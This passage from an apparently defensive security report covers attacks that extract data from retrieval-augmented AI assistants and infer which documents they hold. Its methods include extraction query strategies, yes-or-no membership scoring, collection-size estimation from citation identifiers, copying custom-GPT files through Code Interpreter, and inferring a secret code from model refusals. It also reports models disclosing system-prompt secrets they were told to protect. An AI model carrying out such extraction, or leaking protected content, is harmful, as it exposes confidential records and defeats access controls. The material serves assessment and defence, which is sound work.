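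The ranking of the three attacks is less certain than the table suggests. The SNAPRAG team ran its competitors' programs itself and, to save questions, allowed Pirates of the RAG only the first of its several ways of requesting text. When the team substituted SNAPRAG's way of requesting text, Pirates of the RAG recovered half of the Wikipedia collection in 855 questions, down from 1,671 and fewer than the 942 SNAPRAG took. On Neural Bridge, Pirates of the RAG had originally needed 798 questions to recover half of the collection, but with the same change it had not recovered half after 10,000. An assessor who runs one published program and extracts little has therefore learned about that program in that configuration, but not much about the product.

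Results also vary between runs of the same program. The separate cost measurement provides a second set of counts of the questions needed to reach half of each collection. SNAPRAG's counts differed from the first set by up to 9%, and Pirates of the RAG's by up to 15%. Small differences between products could easily come from this variation.

He and colleagues tested larger models, most of them commercial. Without defences, their own attack recovered the following shares of 1,000 medical conversations, with 10 retrieved per question:

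| Language model | After 100 questions (the minimum) | After 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.5% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.4% | 48.7% |

Random draws would have covered 63% after 100 questions and 95% after 300. To check that the text came from the knowledge base, the team ran the same attack on the models without it and recovered nothing.

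The benchmark by Qi and colleagues compares six attacks, all designed by others, under the same conditions. The scores below measure retrieval effectiveness without defences, averaged over four collections of about 1,300 to 517,000 entries. For the last column, Qi and colleagues changed each attack so that its questions also had to differ from one another.

| Attack | Uses earlier replies | Original score | With more varied questions |
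|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | Yes | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Random embeddings | No | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| CopyBreak | Yes | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| IKEA | Yes | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| Random tokens | No | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| Random text | No | 11.7% | 12.4% |

An attack that ignored every reply came second, and it came first once its questions were more varied. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee good exploration, since an attack can learn from each reply and still keep asking about the same part of the collection. DGEA's lead also depends on knowing the target's embedding model. The gains in the last column show that the published versions could be improved, so an assessor should not treat their scores as an upper limit.

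These percentages cannot be converted into coverage, because the paper gives the number of questions, 200, only for its cost comparison. Even if it gave the number for these results, an average over collections of such different sizes would not correspond to any single share.

All the language models in these experiments are now old. The Llama 3 and Phi-3.5 models date from 2024, the benchmark's other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 7B, and the four that He and colleagues attacked have all had successors. Newer models could leak more or less. Qi and colleagues found that the commercial models complied more faithfully than the small open ones when an attack asked for copies, which they attribute to better instruction-following. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked less than the other three models in the table above. The retrieval results should stay valid longer, because the retriever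 chooses passages before the language model receives any input.

### Ordinary questions and paraphrased answers

IKEA uses ordinary questions and no requests for copies, so it tests what a patient user could learn. Wang and colleagues ran it with 256 questions, each of which supplied 4 passages to the model, so it could reach at most 1,024 passages. They state in their introduction that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks, but this is a share of the passages supplied, not of the whole collection. The table converts their results for Llama 3.1 8B without defences into coverage of the collection.

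| Collection | Entries | Retrieval effectiveness | Different passages reached | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 112,000 | 87% | 891 | 0.8% |
| Harry Potter questions and answers | 26,000 | 67% | 686 | 2.6% |
| Pokémon descriptions | 1,270 | 61% | 625 | 49% |

The collection with the lowest score was by far the most exposed. The company's knowledge base is close to it in size, so the bottom row is the relevant one for its assessor. A hospital with 112,000 records could take some comfort from the top row, but exposing 891 patients' conversations would be a serious breach whatever the percentage.

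IKEA scored far higher here than its 24.5% average in the benchmark, and it beat DGEA, which had outscored it there. DGEA scored between 27% and 41% on this system. When Wang and colleagues switched the target to an embedding model that differed from the attacker's, DGEA fell to between 13% and 17%, while IKEA scored between 42% and 91%. The two teams used different collections and slightly different formulas, since Wang and colleagues leave out passages behind refused questions. Wang and colleagues also designed IKEA and had an interest in its success, but that alone cannot explain such a wide gap. An assessor who has to choose one attack for a test cannot safely rely on either ranking.

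IKEA did not recover the passages it reached word for word. Without defences, the wording scores were between 0.27 and 0.30 on the three collections, and the similarity of meaning was between 0.66 and 0.79. When Wang and colleagues put the same questions to the model without the knowledge base, its answers still had a similarity of 0.58 to 0.64 to the documents, because any competent answer about asthma will resemble a medical record about asthma. For the Pokémon collection, access to the documents raised similarity only from 0.58 to 0.66. A tester who reports similarity of meaning should therefore also report the score without the knowledge base. Access to the documents made a clearer difference to the wording scores, which roughly doubled on all three collections.

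IKEA also worked on BBC news articles from June 2025, which are newer than the training data of both the target's model and the attacker's. Its retrieval effectiveness on these articles was 59%, so the attack does not depend on the model having memorised the documents.

A test that counts only copied text can miss almost all of this kind of extraction. Coşğun and colleagues also ran RAGCrawler, a program that collects facts from natural answers, for 1,000 questions on each of their five collections. Measured by ROUGE-L, it recovered at most 1% of any collection. Yet the questions it classed as productive had retrieved between 38.4% and 84.1% of the documents. On Wikipedia, RAGCrawler reached 63.9%, compared with 51.5% for SNAPRAG with the same number of questions.

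The true extent of the leak lies between those two measures. A document counts as reached if the retriever supplied it for a productive question, even if the answer drew only on other documents. With 10 documents supplied for each answer, many could be counted even though nothing from them was disclosed. The number reached is best treated as an upper limit on what the answers could have disclosed.

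To measure how much an attacker had learned, Wang and colleagues gave the recovered text to a language model and asked it multiple-choice questions about the original collections. Filters screened the attacker's questions in these tests. With text recovered by the IKEA attack, the model scored 93% on the medical questions and 92% on the Pokémon ones. Two other attacks recovered nothing, so the model had no text to draw on and scored 44% and 17%.

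At 4 passages each, even 512 questions would have reached fewer than 2% of the medical collection's entries, so those scores cannot mean that most of the collection came out. The exam probably dealt mainly with entries that the attack had reached. If so, the scores show that IKEA's paraphrases kept the facts in those entries, but they don't measure how many facts the attacker was missing.

In a harder test, closer to what a competitor would want, the team used IKEA to put 512 questions to a system holding Pokémon descriptions, built a substitute RAG system from the answers, and tested it on 1,000 entries. The substitute answered 43% of the multiple-choice questions correctly when the original had filters on incoming questions, and 41% when it had a filter on copied text in its replies. In another of the team's tests, the original system scored between 92% and 94% on questions about the same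 collection, but the two tests may not have used the same questions, so the comparison is approximate. The substitute would be a poor replacement for a subscription, but the attacker had used only about twice the minimum number of questions.

How much a paraphrase matters depends on the company's written rules on acceptable disclosure. The company allows staff to have the market report's facts, so a substitute built from them would not break its rule about wording, although the publisher might object and the licence may forbid it. A paraphrased pay review, however, is as damaging as the original. To measure that leak, the company could write exam questions about a random sample of all its pay reviews and count how many questions a model can answer from the recovered replies. Drawing the sample before the test begins avoids inflating the score by asking only about what the attacker found.

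## Checking whether answers, citations and file names show which documents exist

Membership inference can do harm without recovering any text, so it would not count as a leak if leaks were measured by coverage. Suppose the company's board is considering a merger with a competitor, and the knowledge base contains a file about the merger. An employee who confirms that the file exists could buy shares in the competitor without reading the file.

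*E-MIA* (2026) mentions that an attacker may learn whether a document is in the knowledge base and whether the system can retrieve it. The difference matters in a company where permission checks keep some files out of some people's searches. A merger file can safely be in the knowledge base as long as employees without permission to see it see exactly what they would if it were absent.

### Confirming a document through answers

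An attacker can confirm that a document is present without asking about it directly. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) ask the assistant 30 yes-or-no questions per document, each about a detail that few other documents would contain. Each question comes with a short description of the document, so that the retriever will find the document if it is there. A separate language model with access to the document's text supplies the correct answers. If the document is in the knowledge base, the assistant should get most of the questions right. Otherwise it has to guess or say that it can't answer.

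The attacker adds up the results in a score,

(C − λU) / n,

where n is the number of questions, C is the number of correct replies, U is the number of "don't know" replies, and λ sets the penalty for each of those. Suppose λ is 0.5. A document with 24 correct replies and 2 "don't know" replies out of 30 scores 0.77, while one with 11 correct and 14 "don't know" scores 0.13. The attacker declares a document present if its score exceeds a threshold.

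Naseh and colleagues tested this on three collections of scientific and medical documents. For each collection, they chose 1,000 documents in the knowledge base and 1,000 that were not. The target system reworded every question before searching and retrieved 3 documents per question. The table shows the true positive rate, the share of stored documents that the attack correctly identified, with the threshold set so that the attack wrongly identified 1% of the absent documents as present.

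| Collection | Phi-4 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Command R 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 89.7% | 50.7% | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| TREC-COVID | 51.9% | 29.2% | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| SCIDOCS | 88.7% | 67.2% | 90.9% | 76.0% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified between 51.3% and 99.8% of the stored documents.

A positive result is more reliable when the document was already likely to exist. Suppose an employee checks 1,000 possible documents, of which only 10 exist. At the 50.7% detection rate for Llama on NFCorpus, the attack will find about 5 of the 10 and wrongly report about 10 of the other 990, so two out of three positive results will be wrong. If half of the 1,000 exist, about 98% of positive results will be right. The attack is therefore much better for confirming a well-founded suspicion than for searching for unknown files.

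The attack also requires the attacker to have the document, since both the questions and the correct answers come from its text. An employee who has only heard a rumour about a merger could not use it in this form. Someone with a leaked draft could use it to check that the draft is genuine, and a publisher could use it to find out whether a company has loaded the publisher's report. The attacker may not need the exact wording. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) reports strong true positive rates for attackers who had only a paraphrase, although the systems in that study retrieved worked examples to guide the model. An employee who attended the merger meetings might know enough to write useful questions, but Naseh and colleagues did not test attackers with partial knowledge.

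Setting the score threshold is another obstacle. Naseh and colleagues assume that the attacker has similar documents known to be absent and can see how they score. Even a rough estimate of a 1% false positive rate would require at least 100 such documents, or 3,000 questions at 30 per document. The questions are cheap, since preparing an attack on one document cost less than $0.02 at January 2025 prices.

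Short documents are harder to confirm because two or three lines don't contain enough information for 30 different questions. Generic documents are also harder because they contain too few distinctive details. Some absent documents scored highly because the language model could answer the questions without them or because the knowledge base held something similar. The team had removed near-copies of the absent documents before testing, but a company might keep five drafts of a merger plan, and the attack might then confirm a draft that isn't in the knowledge base. The experiment would count that as an error, but the employee would still have learned about the merger.

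*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that needs only 5 questions per document. It replaces the yes-or-no questions with open ones and uses a small language model to check whether the document supports each sentence of the reply. In tests on the same three collections, its true positive rate was between 30.6% and 90.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. When the yes-or-no attack was limited to 5 questions, it identified no documents at that false positive rate in 11 of 12 combinations of collection and model. This is probably because, with so few questions, more than 1% of the absent documents get a perfect score by luck, so even requiring a perfect score would wrongly flag too many of them. Looking for one file on each of 300 employees would take 1,500 questions with the newer attack, instead of 9,000.

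Retrieving more documents per question doesn't reliably protect against these attacks. The attack by Naseh and colleagues generally became weaker as the number of documents rose, but the one by Nguyen and colleagues worked about equally well with anywhere from 3 to 20. Screening questions for suspicious wording also does little. A GPT-4o classifier flagged only 1.2% of the questions that Naseh and colleagues used.

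An assessor who runs such an attack should repeat it with retrieval switched off, because the model may know the answers from its training. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, the AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen stored document scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one) fell to between 0.48 and 0.52. That is no better than guessing, so the signal had come from the knowledge base. *SMA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) bases its audit on switching retrieval off, which an outsider usually cannot do. The audit sorts material into what the model learned in training, what it retrieved and what appears in neither.

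### Hiding the closest document

Questions written to confirm one document tend to resemble that document far more than any other. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, use this resemblance in a defence called Mirabel. For each question, the software looks at the similarity scores that the retriever has already calculated. It sets aside the highest score and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It then works out how high the top score could plausibly be if all n scores came from the same normal distribution. The threshold is

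μ + σ(√(2 ln n) + c / √(2 ln n)),

where c is about 2.97 if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the company's 1,000 passages, this comes to about μ + 4.5σ. If the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.06, Mirabel flags any question with a top score above 0.57.

Mirabel responds to a flagged question by removing the closest document from the search results and letting the model answer from the next closest ones, rather than by refusing. The attacker then gets much the same reply whether or not the document is in the knowledge base.

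Without the defence, the 30-question attack was 40, 38 and 25 percentage points better than guessing on NFCorpus, SCIDOCS and TREC-COVID. Mirabel reduced this advantage to about 1, 1 and 8 points. It worked less well against an older attack, in which the attacker blanks out words in the document and has the system fill them in. That attack's average advantage across the three collections fell from 37 points to 9.

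To measure how Mirabel affected ordinary users, Choi and colleagues put 200 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets to a system that searched Wikipedia. With 5 passages per question, Mirabel lowered the share of replies containing the right answer from 27.2% to 25.3% on one set and from 73.0% to 70.0% on the other. They also tested a system that added noise to the model's choice of words to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. That system scored 3.0% and 25.5%, a much larger drop than Mirabel's.

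Mirabel did much worse when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on the ordinary questions that come with the three scientific and medical collections. It flagged 60% of them on NFCorpus, 88% on SCIDOCS and 52% on TREC-COVID, far above the intended 5%. The two teams used different default embedding models, which may account for part of the gap. However, Choi and colleagues' detection figures for one attack on NFCorpus also imply false alarms on about 31% of the questions that were harmless or concerned absent documents. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the high rates to the questions, which concern specific documents in the collection, as many workplace questions do.

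The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the documents repeat one another. Wikipedia often states the same fact in several places, so another passage can replace the hidden one. The company, however, may have only one passage on parental leave. If an employee asks how many weeks the company offers, the question will closely match that passage, and Mirabel could hide the only text that answers it. Before the company adopts Mirabel, an assessor should test it on a sample of real staff questions and count how often it hides the passage that contains the answer.

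Mirabel makes most sense where the system must use documents to answer people who aren't allowed to know which ones it holds. Choi and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that consults private patient records to advise the public. The company can protect the merger file more simply by checking permissions before retrieval, since ordinary staff don't need answers based on it.

### What each part of a citation gives away

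If the assistant cites its sources by title, an employee may need only one question, instead of the 30, to confirm that a document exists, and does not need a copy of it. The answer might cite "Merger with Northfield, draft 3", for example.

No study appears to have directly measured how much citations leak. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, classify 118 studies of RAG defences by what each one measured. One of their seven families includes whether a system attributes its answers to the right documents, but none covers what the citations disclose. *CiteShade* (2026) studies attacks on citations, but its subject is false attribution, in which a system cites one source for a claim that came from another. The effects in the following table are therefore inferred from how citations work rather than measured.

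| Part of the citation | What one citation discloses | What comparing citations adds |
|---|---|---|
| Title or file name | That the document exists, and often its subject, date and the people involved | An outline of a department's work, and a naming pattern that suggests other titles |
| Stable identifier | Little, unless it contains a date, department or serial number | Which answers share a source, roughly how many documents there are, and when one appears or disappears |
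| Link | Names of folders, sites or owners, and whether the document opens | The folder structure, and changes in access |
| Quoted snippet | Some of the original wording | Longer stretches of text, when snippets overlap or adjoin |
| Page number | A minimum length for the document | The order of the recovered facts, and which pages are still missing |
| Number and order of sources | How many documents the system is willing to show, and which it ranked highest | Which subjects a document covers, and gaps where a filter has removed a source |

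A stable identifier can show that separate answers draw on the same document, even if it is a code like "d-8841" that means nothing to an outsider. For example, an employee might learn from three separate answers that about forty jobs will be cut, that something will happen in March, and that the company is ending a lease. These facts could be unrelated, but if all three answers cite d-8841, they probably describe one plan.

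Identifiers also help an attacker estimate the size of the collection, which Coşğun and colleagues say attackers cannot otherwise know. Suppose one batch of questions brings up 120 different identifiers and another brings up 100, of which 12 were also in the first batch. The first batch therefore probably makes up about 12% of the collection, which would put the collection's size at 120 / 0.12, or 1,000. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and recapturing animals. The method assumes that every passage is equally likely to come up, but retrievers favour some passages over others. This increases the overlap, so the estimate would usually be too low.

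Serial numbers reveal totals more directly. If an employee has seen five disciplinary file numbers and the highest is 60, a standard estimate of the total is 60 + 60/5 − 1, or 71. This too assumes that the five are a random sample and that numbering started at 1.

Comparing responses over time can reveal when a document was added. An employee might ask the same question about a competitor every Monday and get the same three sources. If a fourth appears in May, somebody has just filed something on the subject. Even if the title is hidden and the answer hasn't changed, the date alone could be valuable to someone thinking of buying shares. Repeating a question after a deletion can also show whether the system still uses a document that the company believes is gone. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a confidential document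 that had supposedly been deleted.

The number of sources shown can reveal that a document was filtered out after retrieval. If an assistant normally shows four sources but removes any the user isn't allowed to open, an answer with only three suggests that a restricted document was among the best matches. The user can then vary the question to see which subjects produce fewer than four sources. Replacing the removed document with the next permitted match, or checking permissions before the search, removes this signal.

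A link that doesn't open can still reveal that a closed document exists. The system should respond to a request for a closed document exactly as it would if the document had never existed, including in the parts of the response that a browser doesn't display. In one system, a user who followed a link to a closed document saw the message "File not found", but the response carried the error code 403, which means access is forbidden, instead of 404, the usual code for a missing page.

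The reliability of a citation also depends on how it is produced. If software copies the title from the retrieved record, the title is good evidence that the document exists, but a language model that writes its own references may invent them. An attacker who can't tell which method the product uses can't be sure that a cited document exists.

### File names and files from custom GPTs

The nearest thing to a measurement of leaking titles and identifiers concerns OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and can load with up to 20 files. For *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, examined store data on 651,022 custom GPTs from July 2024, of which 154,870 had files. They also held one conversation with each of 1,466 GPTs, recording the replies and the messages that passed between OpenAI's servers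 and the user's browser. They found five sources of leakage:

| Source | What it exposed | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Store data | Identifiers, types and number of files | Custom GPTs with files in the store data |
| First message of a conversation | Identifiers, titles, types and sizes | Sent at the start of every conversation |
| Messages from the file search tool | Identifiers, titles and full contents | 55.3% of the files in the tested GPTs |
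| Code Interpreter, a tool that runs programs | Original files | 284 of 296 GPTs with the tool switched on, and none of 154 with it off |
| Replies to direct requests | File names and other details, some of them invented | Titles 84.2% accurate with Code Interpreter on, 65.4% with it off |

The first three leaks happened regardless of what the model wrote, because the servers sent the browser more data than it needed to display. Anyone who inspected the traffic could read the rest, but an assessor who looks only at the screen would miss leaks of this kind. Hiding a title in the page's design does not protect it if the server still sends it to the browser.

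The Code Interpreter leak occurred in the same system that gave the "File not found" message. The permission check covered the uploaded file but not copies of it, so users who could not download the original could have the tool make a copy and download that. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 of the PDF files they obtained this way, and 163 contained an explicit copyright notice. Instructions to the model gave uneven protection. One stopped every download when it was the GPT's only instruction, but stopped none when the team combined it with any of three ordinary system prompts.

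The team had the true titles from the server messages, so they could check the file names in the GPTs' replies. Some replies listed only part of the files, and others included names of files that didn't exist. Earlier studies had counted any file name in a reply as a successful leak, which must have inflated some of their results. An assessor should compare every file name in a reply with the real list.

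Shen and colleagues reported the flaws to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. This does not show that OpenAI has fixed them. The rates describe the platform at the time of the tests and may not hold for the current product, which would need to be tested again. The team recommends that builders switch off Code Interpreter and give files random names, and that OpenAI remove unnecessary data on the server instead of in the browser.

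### Designing citations that a reader can still check

Removing all citations would stop these leaks, but readers could no longer check an answer. Nobody appears to have measured the drawbacks of less drastic options, so an operator has to judge them by reasoning and by testing them with its own staff.

Permission checks should cover every part of every citation, including the title and snippet. The software should run these checks when it produces the reply and again when someone reopens an old conversation, since access rights may have changed. In a shared conversation, it has to check the permissions of everyone who can read the reply. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) discusses such multi-user settings, including email assistants and shared writing tools, and calls for software to enforce access rules deterministically.

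Checking only the citations is not enough. If the model has read a document the employee isn't allowed to open and the software removes only the citation, the employee still receives the content and has no source to verify it with. The software should discard that reply and generate a new one without the document. This takes nothing away from employees who are allowed to open all the sources, but others lose the claim as well as the citation, so their answer may be less complete than one a manager would get.

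Citation labels that change with each session make it harder to compare citations over time. The software can calculate each label from the document's permanent identifier and a secret key that it replaces for every session. The label stays the same within a session, so a reader can see when three claims rest on a single document. The reader can't use the label to discuss the source with a colleague or find it again in a later session, although the operator can keep a private record for auditors. Random file names of the kind Shen and colleagues suggest give less protection, because outsiders can still use a name that never changes to group answers and date new documents. Changing labels don't help if the citation also shows a title, link or distinctive snippet that stays the same, and they don't prevent comparisons within one long session.

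Some operators may want to cite closed documents under a label such as "internal source" instead of their titles. Readers then can't judge whether the source is an approved policy or a rough draft. Adding a document type and year would help, but each detail narrows down what the document could be. The label also confirms that a relevant closed document exists. That might be acceptable for board minutes, which everyone knows the board keeps, but not for the merger file or a disciplinary file. The company has decided that staff should see no sign of those files, so the assistant must neither cite nor use them.

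Short snippets limit how much wording each citation reveals, but their length matters less than how the software chooses them. Suppose the licensed market report has 20,000 words, divided into 100 passages of 200 words, and each snippet has 25 words. If the software picks the words most relevant to each question, different questions will reveal different words, and 800 well-placed snippets could cover the whole report. If it always shows the same 25 words from a passage, the snippets can never reveal more than 2,500 words, or 12.5% of the report. The answers could still quote more, so they need their own limit.

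A fixed snippet will often miss the sentence that supports the claim, and even a well-chosen snippet can omit a qualification in the next sentence. This matters little for the market report, because all staff are allowed to read it and can follow a link to the page. A reader who cannot open the document has only the snippet, so shortening it may leave them unable to check the answer.

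## Checking what refusals give away

A refusal can reveal hidden data even though it repeats nothing from the knowledge base. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed this for databases that refuse questions whose answers would expose someone's data, in *Simulatable auditing* (2005), whose later journal version is titled *Denials leak information* (2013). When the decision to refuse depends on the hidden data, a person who knows or guesses the rule can work backwards from a refusal to the data.

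### Working backwards from a refusal

Suppose three people in the company received bonuses, and the assistant has told an employee that the highest was 9,000. The employee now asks for the higher of the first two people's bonuses. If the true answer is 7,000, giving it would reveal that the third person's bonus was 9,000. If the true answer is 9,000, giving it would not expose the third person's bonus, because the employee would still know only that it was at most 9,000.

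The company therefore has the assistant refuse only when the answer would expose the third bonus. But an employee who gets a refusal can conclude that the true answer is below 9,000, so the third person must have received 9,000, which is the figure the refusal was meant to hide.

Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two more cases, which he credits to Nissim. In one, a database reports that three numbers add up to 15 and then refuses to give the largest. If the largest were 7, nobody could tell which of the three it was, or what the other two were. The answer would expose individual numbers only if it were 5, because then all three would have to be 5, so the refusal reveals all three numbers.

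In the other case, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the database counts a number as exposed once someone can narrow it to a range one unit wide. When it refuses to add the first two numbers, the user learns that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers and gets 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two lie between 0 and 1 and the third between 49 and 50.

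The database erred because it checked the new question against its earlier answers but not its earlier refusal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out everything each refusal reveals and adding this to what past answers have revealed before judging the next question. An assessor who keeps a record of what a user could have learned should likewise include what refusals reveal.

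### Refusals that an outsider could predict

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is a simulatable refusal rule, meaning one that an outsider could apply using only what they already know. For a database, the outsider knows the new question and the earlier questions and answers, but not the data. Shmatikov explains the idea with a simulator, a program that must make the same decisions as the real system without seeing the database. If such a program can exist, the user learns nothing new from a refusal, because they could have predicted it by running the program.

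In the bonus example, an outsider knows only that the highest of the three bonuses is 9,000. For some sets of bonuses that fit this fact, answering the next question would reveal the third person's bonus, so a simulatable rule refuses it whether the true answer is 7,000 or 9,000. The employee learns nothing from the refusal, but if the true answer is 9,000, the rule has withheld a harmless answer.

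The same approach works for partial knowledge. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* starts from a policy that rejects a question if the answer would let an attacker give the true secret a probability above 0.15. A rejection under this policy could itself reveal the secret, so the system checks the limit for every possible secret, not just the true one.

For example, suppose the company will close a site in one of the next twelve months, January to December, and an employee thinks each month is equally likely. The company doesn't want anyone to become more than 25% sure of the month.

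| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Rule that checks only the true month | Rule that checks every possible month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it close before April? | 3 months remain, 33% each | 9 months remain, 11% each | Refuses only if the closure is before April | Always refuses |
| Will it close before July? | 6 months remain, 17% each | 6 months remain, 17% each | Answers | Answers |

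Under the rule that checks only the true month, a refusal to answer the April question means the answer is yes. The rule that checks every month avoids this and can still answer the July question. It must then refuse every question that would divide the remaining six months, because one of the two groups would contain three months or fewer.

### What predictable refusals cost

A rule that refuses whenever any possible answer would expose somebody can block many more questions when the secrets are yes-or-no. Suppose an employee asks how many of ten colleagues have had a disciplinary warning. A count of 0 or 10 would reveal every colleague's status, so the rule must refuse the question even when the true count is 4. Shmatikov points out that a count over yes-or-no data always carries this risk, and that the problem seems to call for checking the actual values. But if refusals depended on those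 values, they would again reveal information.

A more practical rule allows a small chance of exposure. If each of the ten colleagues has a 50% chance of having had a warning, independently of the others, the chance of a count of 0 or 10 is 1 in 512. The company might decide that this is rare enough for it to answer such questions. It then has to answer even when the count is 10, because refusing would reveal that the count was unusual.

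The loss may be small in some large databases. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, reportedly found that a system can check questions about sums in this way with few refusals. That is encouraging for payroll totals but offers little guidance on prose, because nobody can list every document a company might hold and work out what each possible reply would reveal.

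An assistant's refusal rule can still be simulatable if the software decides whether to refuse using only the question and the user's role. For example, a company could set its assistant to refuse every question from ordinary staff about whether a named colleague has a disciplinary record. Anyone can predict that refusal before asking, so it reveals nothing about the colleague. Staff can still ask how the disciplinary process works.

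The company might instead block any question that contains "Northfield", the name of the competitor in its merger file. This rule also depends only on the question, but an outsider couldn't have predicted it because it is based on the secret. An employee who asks about five competitors and gets a refusal for one of them has found the likely merger partner. To prevent this, the company would have to treat questions about a merger with any competitor the same way, including competitors it has never considered merging with.

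### Measuring refusals by language models

Many products leave the decision to the language model, whose response can depend on the protected text in its input. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) tested 363 models in a study called NEVAN, reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, and found that 296 disclosed a secret code from their system prompt at least once. In an appendix, they examine whether a model's refusals can reveal part of the code even when the model doesn't disclose all of it.

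The code was a random string of 16 characters. The system prompt told the model to protect it and not to confirm or deny guesses. The team sent routine requests containing random three-character strings. Some requests also included a three-character fragment of the code, either exact or with a capital letter changed to lower case. The team sent each version to each model 20 times. The table shows how many requests each model refused.

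| Model | No fragment | Exact fragment | Fragment with the wrong capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

MiMo and DeepSeek both behaved as oracles, systems whose visible reactions reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question about hidden content. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is not among the models that disclosed the whole code in the main study, so it would have passed a test that only looked for the code in its replies.

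Chance is unlikely to explain the main difference. If MiMo's eight refusals had nothing to do with the fragment, all eight would fall among the 20 requests containing it only about one time in 600. For DeepSeek's ten refusals, this would happen about one time in 4,600. The three refusals for the wrong capitalisation are less convincing, since chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in nine.

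Suppose for now that MiMo's true refusal rates are 40% with the fragment and 0% without it. If the runs are independent, six repeats of a request that contains the fragment will produce at least one refusal with probability 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. A single refusal would therefore show that the fragment is in the code, and six ordinary replies would make that unlikely.

The information in one reply depends on how sure the attacker was beforehand. At even odds, a refusal raises the attacker's belief from 50% to 100%, but it occurs only 20% of the time. An ordinary reply occurs the other 80% of the time and lowers the belief to 37.5%. To average the two, let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The average information is then

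H(0.2) − ½ H(0.4) = 0.72 − 0.49,

or about 0.24 bits before rounding the two terms. The next table repeats the calculation for other refusal rates, again starting from even odds.

| Refusals when the guess is right | Refusals when the guess is wrong | Information per reply | Belief after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 bit | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.31 bits | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0.24 bits | 100% |
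| 40% | 10% | 0.09 bits | 80% |
| 40% | 30% | 0.01 bits | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 bits | 50% |

Refusals leak information through the difference between how often the product refuses questions about the merger and how often it refuses similar questions about mergers that nobody is planning. An assessor needs to measure both rates, because a product that refuses often does not necessarily leak more than one that seldom refuses.

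Twenty requests per version are too few to estimate refusal rates precisely. With 8 refusals out of 20, MiMo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. At 19%, six repeats would produce a refusal only about 72% of the time. A model that refuses nothing in 20 tries could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 14%. If MiMo refused 14% of requests that had no fragment, a single refusal would raise the attacker's belief from 50% to 74%, rather than to 100%. Gemini's clean result is equally uncertain.

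Assuming even odds also favours the attacker, because a random three-character string has at most about a 1 in 17,000 chance of appearing in a 16-character code of letters and digits. Testing one such string would yield only about 0.0003 bits on average. Serpa and colleagues tested one fragment that they already knew was in the code, and they did not rebuild any secret from refusals. They describe the result as an observed behaviour, not a systematic evaluation.

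Their code also had no meaning, and a model might reveal a salary or a merger plan more or less readily than the code. But the company's own secrets are usually easier to guess than a random code. An employee guessing among six sites, or wondering whether a certain colleague has a disciplinary file, may start quite close to even odds.

### Refusals that identify what they withhold

Some of MiMo's replies made the repeats unnecessary. In two of the examples that Serpa and colleagues print, the model returned everything in the request except one string, and said that this string overlapped with confidential information. Comparing the request with the reply shows exactly which string matched, so a reply meant to be as helpful as possible while protecting the code directly confirmed it.

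In another example, the model returned the entire request but added a note that it couldn't confirm or deny whether any of the strings related to the protected code. Nobody had asked about a code, so the note disclosed that a secret existed. A test that sorts replies into "complied" and "refused" would label this one "complied" and miss the disclosure. Assessors should therefore compare whole replies rather than only count refusals.

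DeepSeek's refusals gave no reason and did not mention the secret, but they still depended on whether the fragment was present. Removing explanations reduces what a single refusal reveals but does not make it safe.

A workplace assistant can make the same mistake in ordinary conversation. Suppose an employee asks for an overview of the company's main competitors, and the assistant replies that it can't discuss the proposed merger with Northfield. The employee didn't know about the proposal, and learns of it from the refusal.

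Telling the model to refuse more discreetly is a weak remedy, since Serpa and colleagues had already told their models not to confirm or deny guesses. Having the software replace the model's refusal with a fixed text is safer. The wording of the refusal then gives nothing away, although the employee may still notice which questions lead to the fixed text.

### Secrets that show through avoidance

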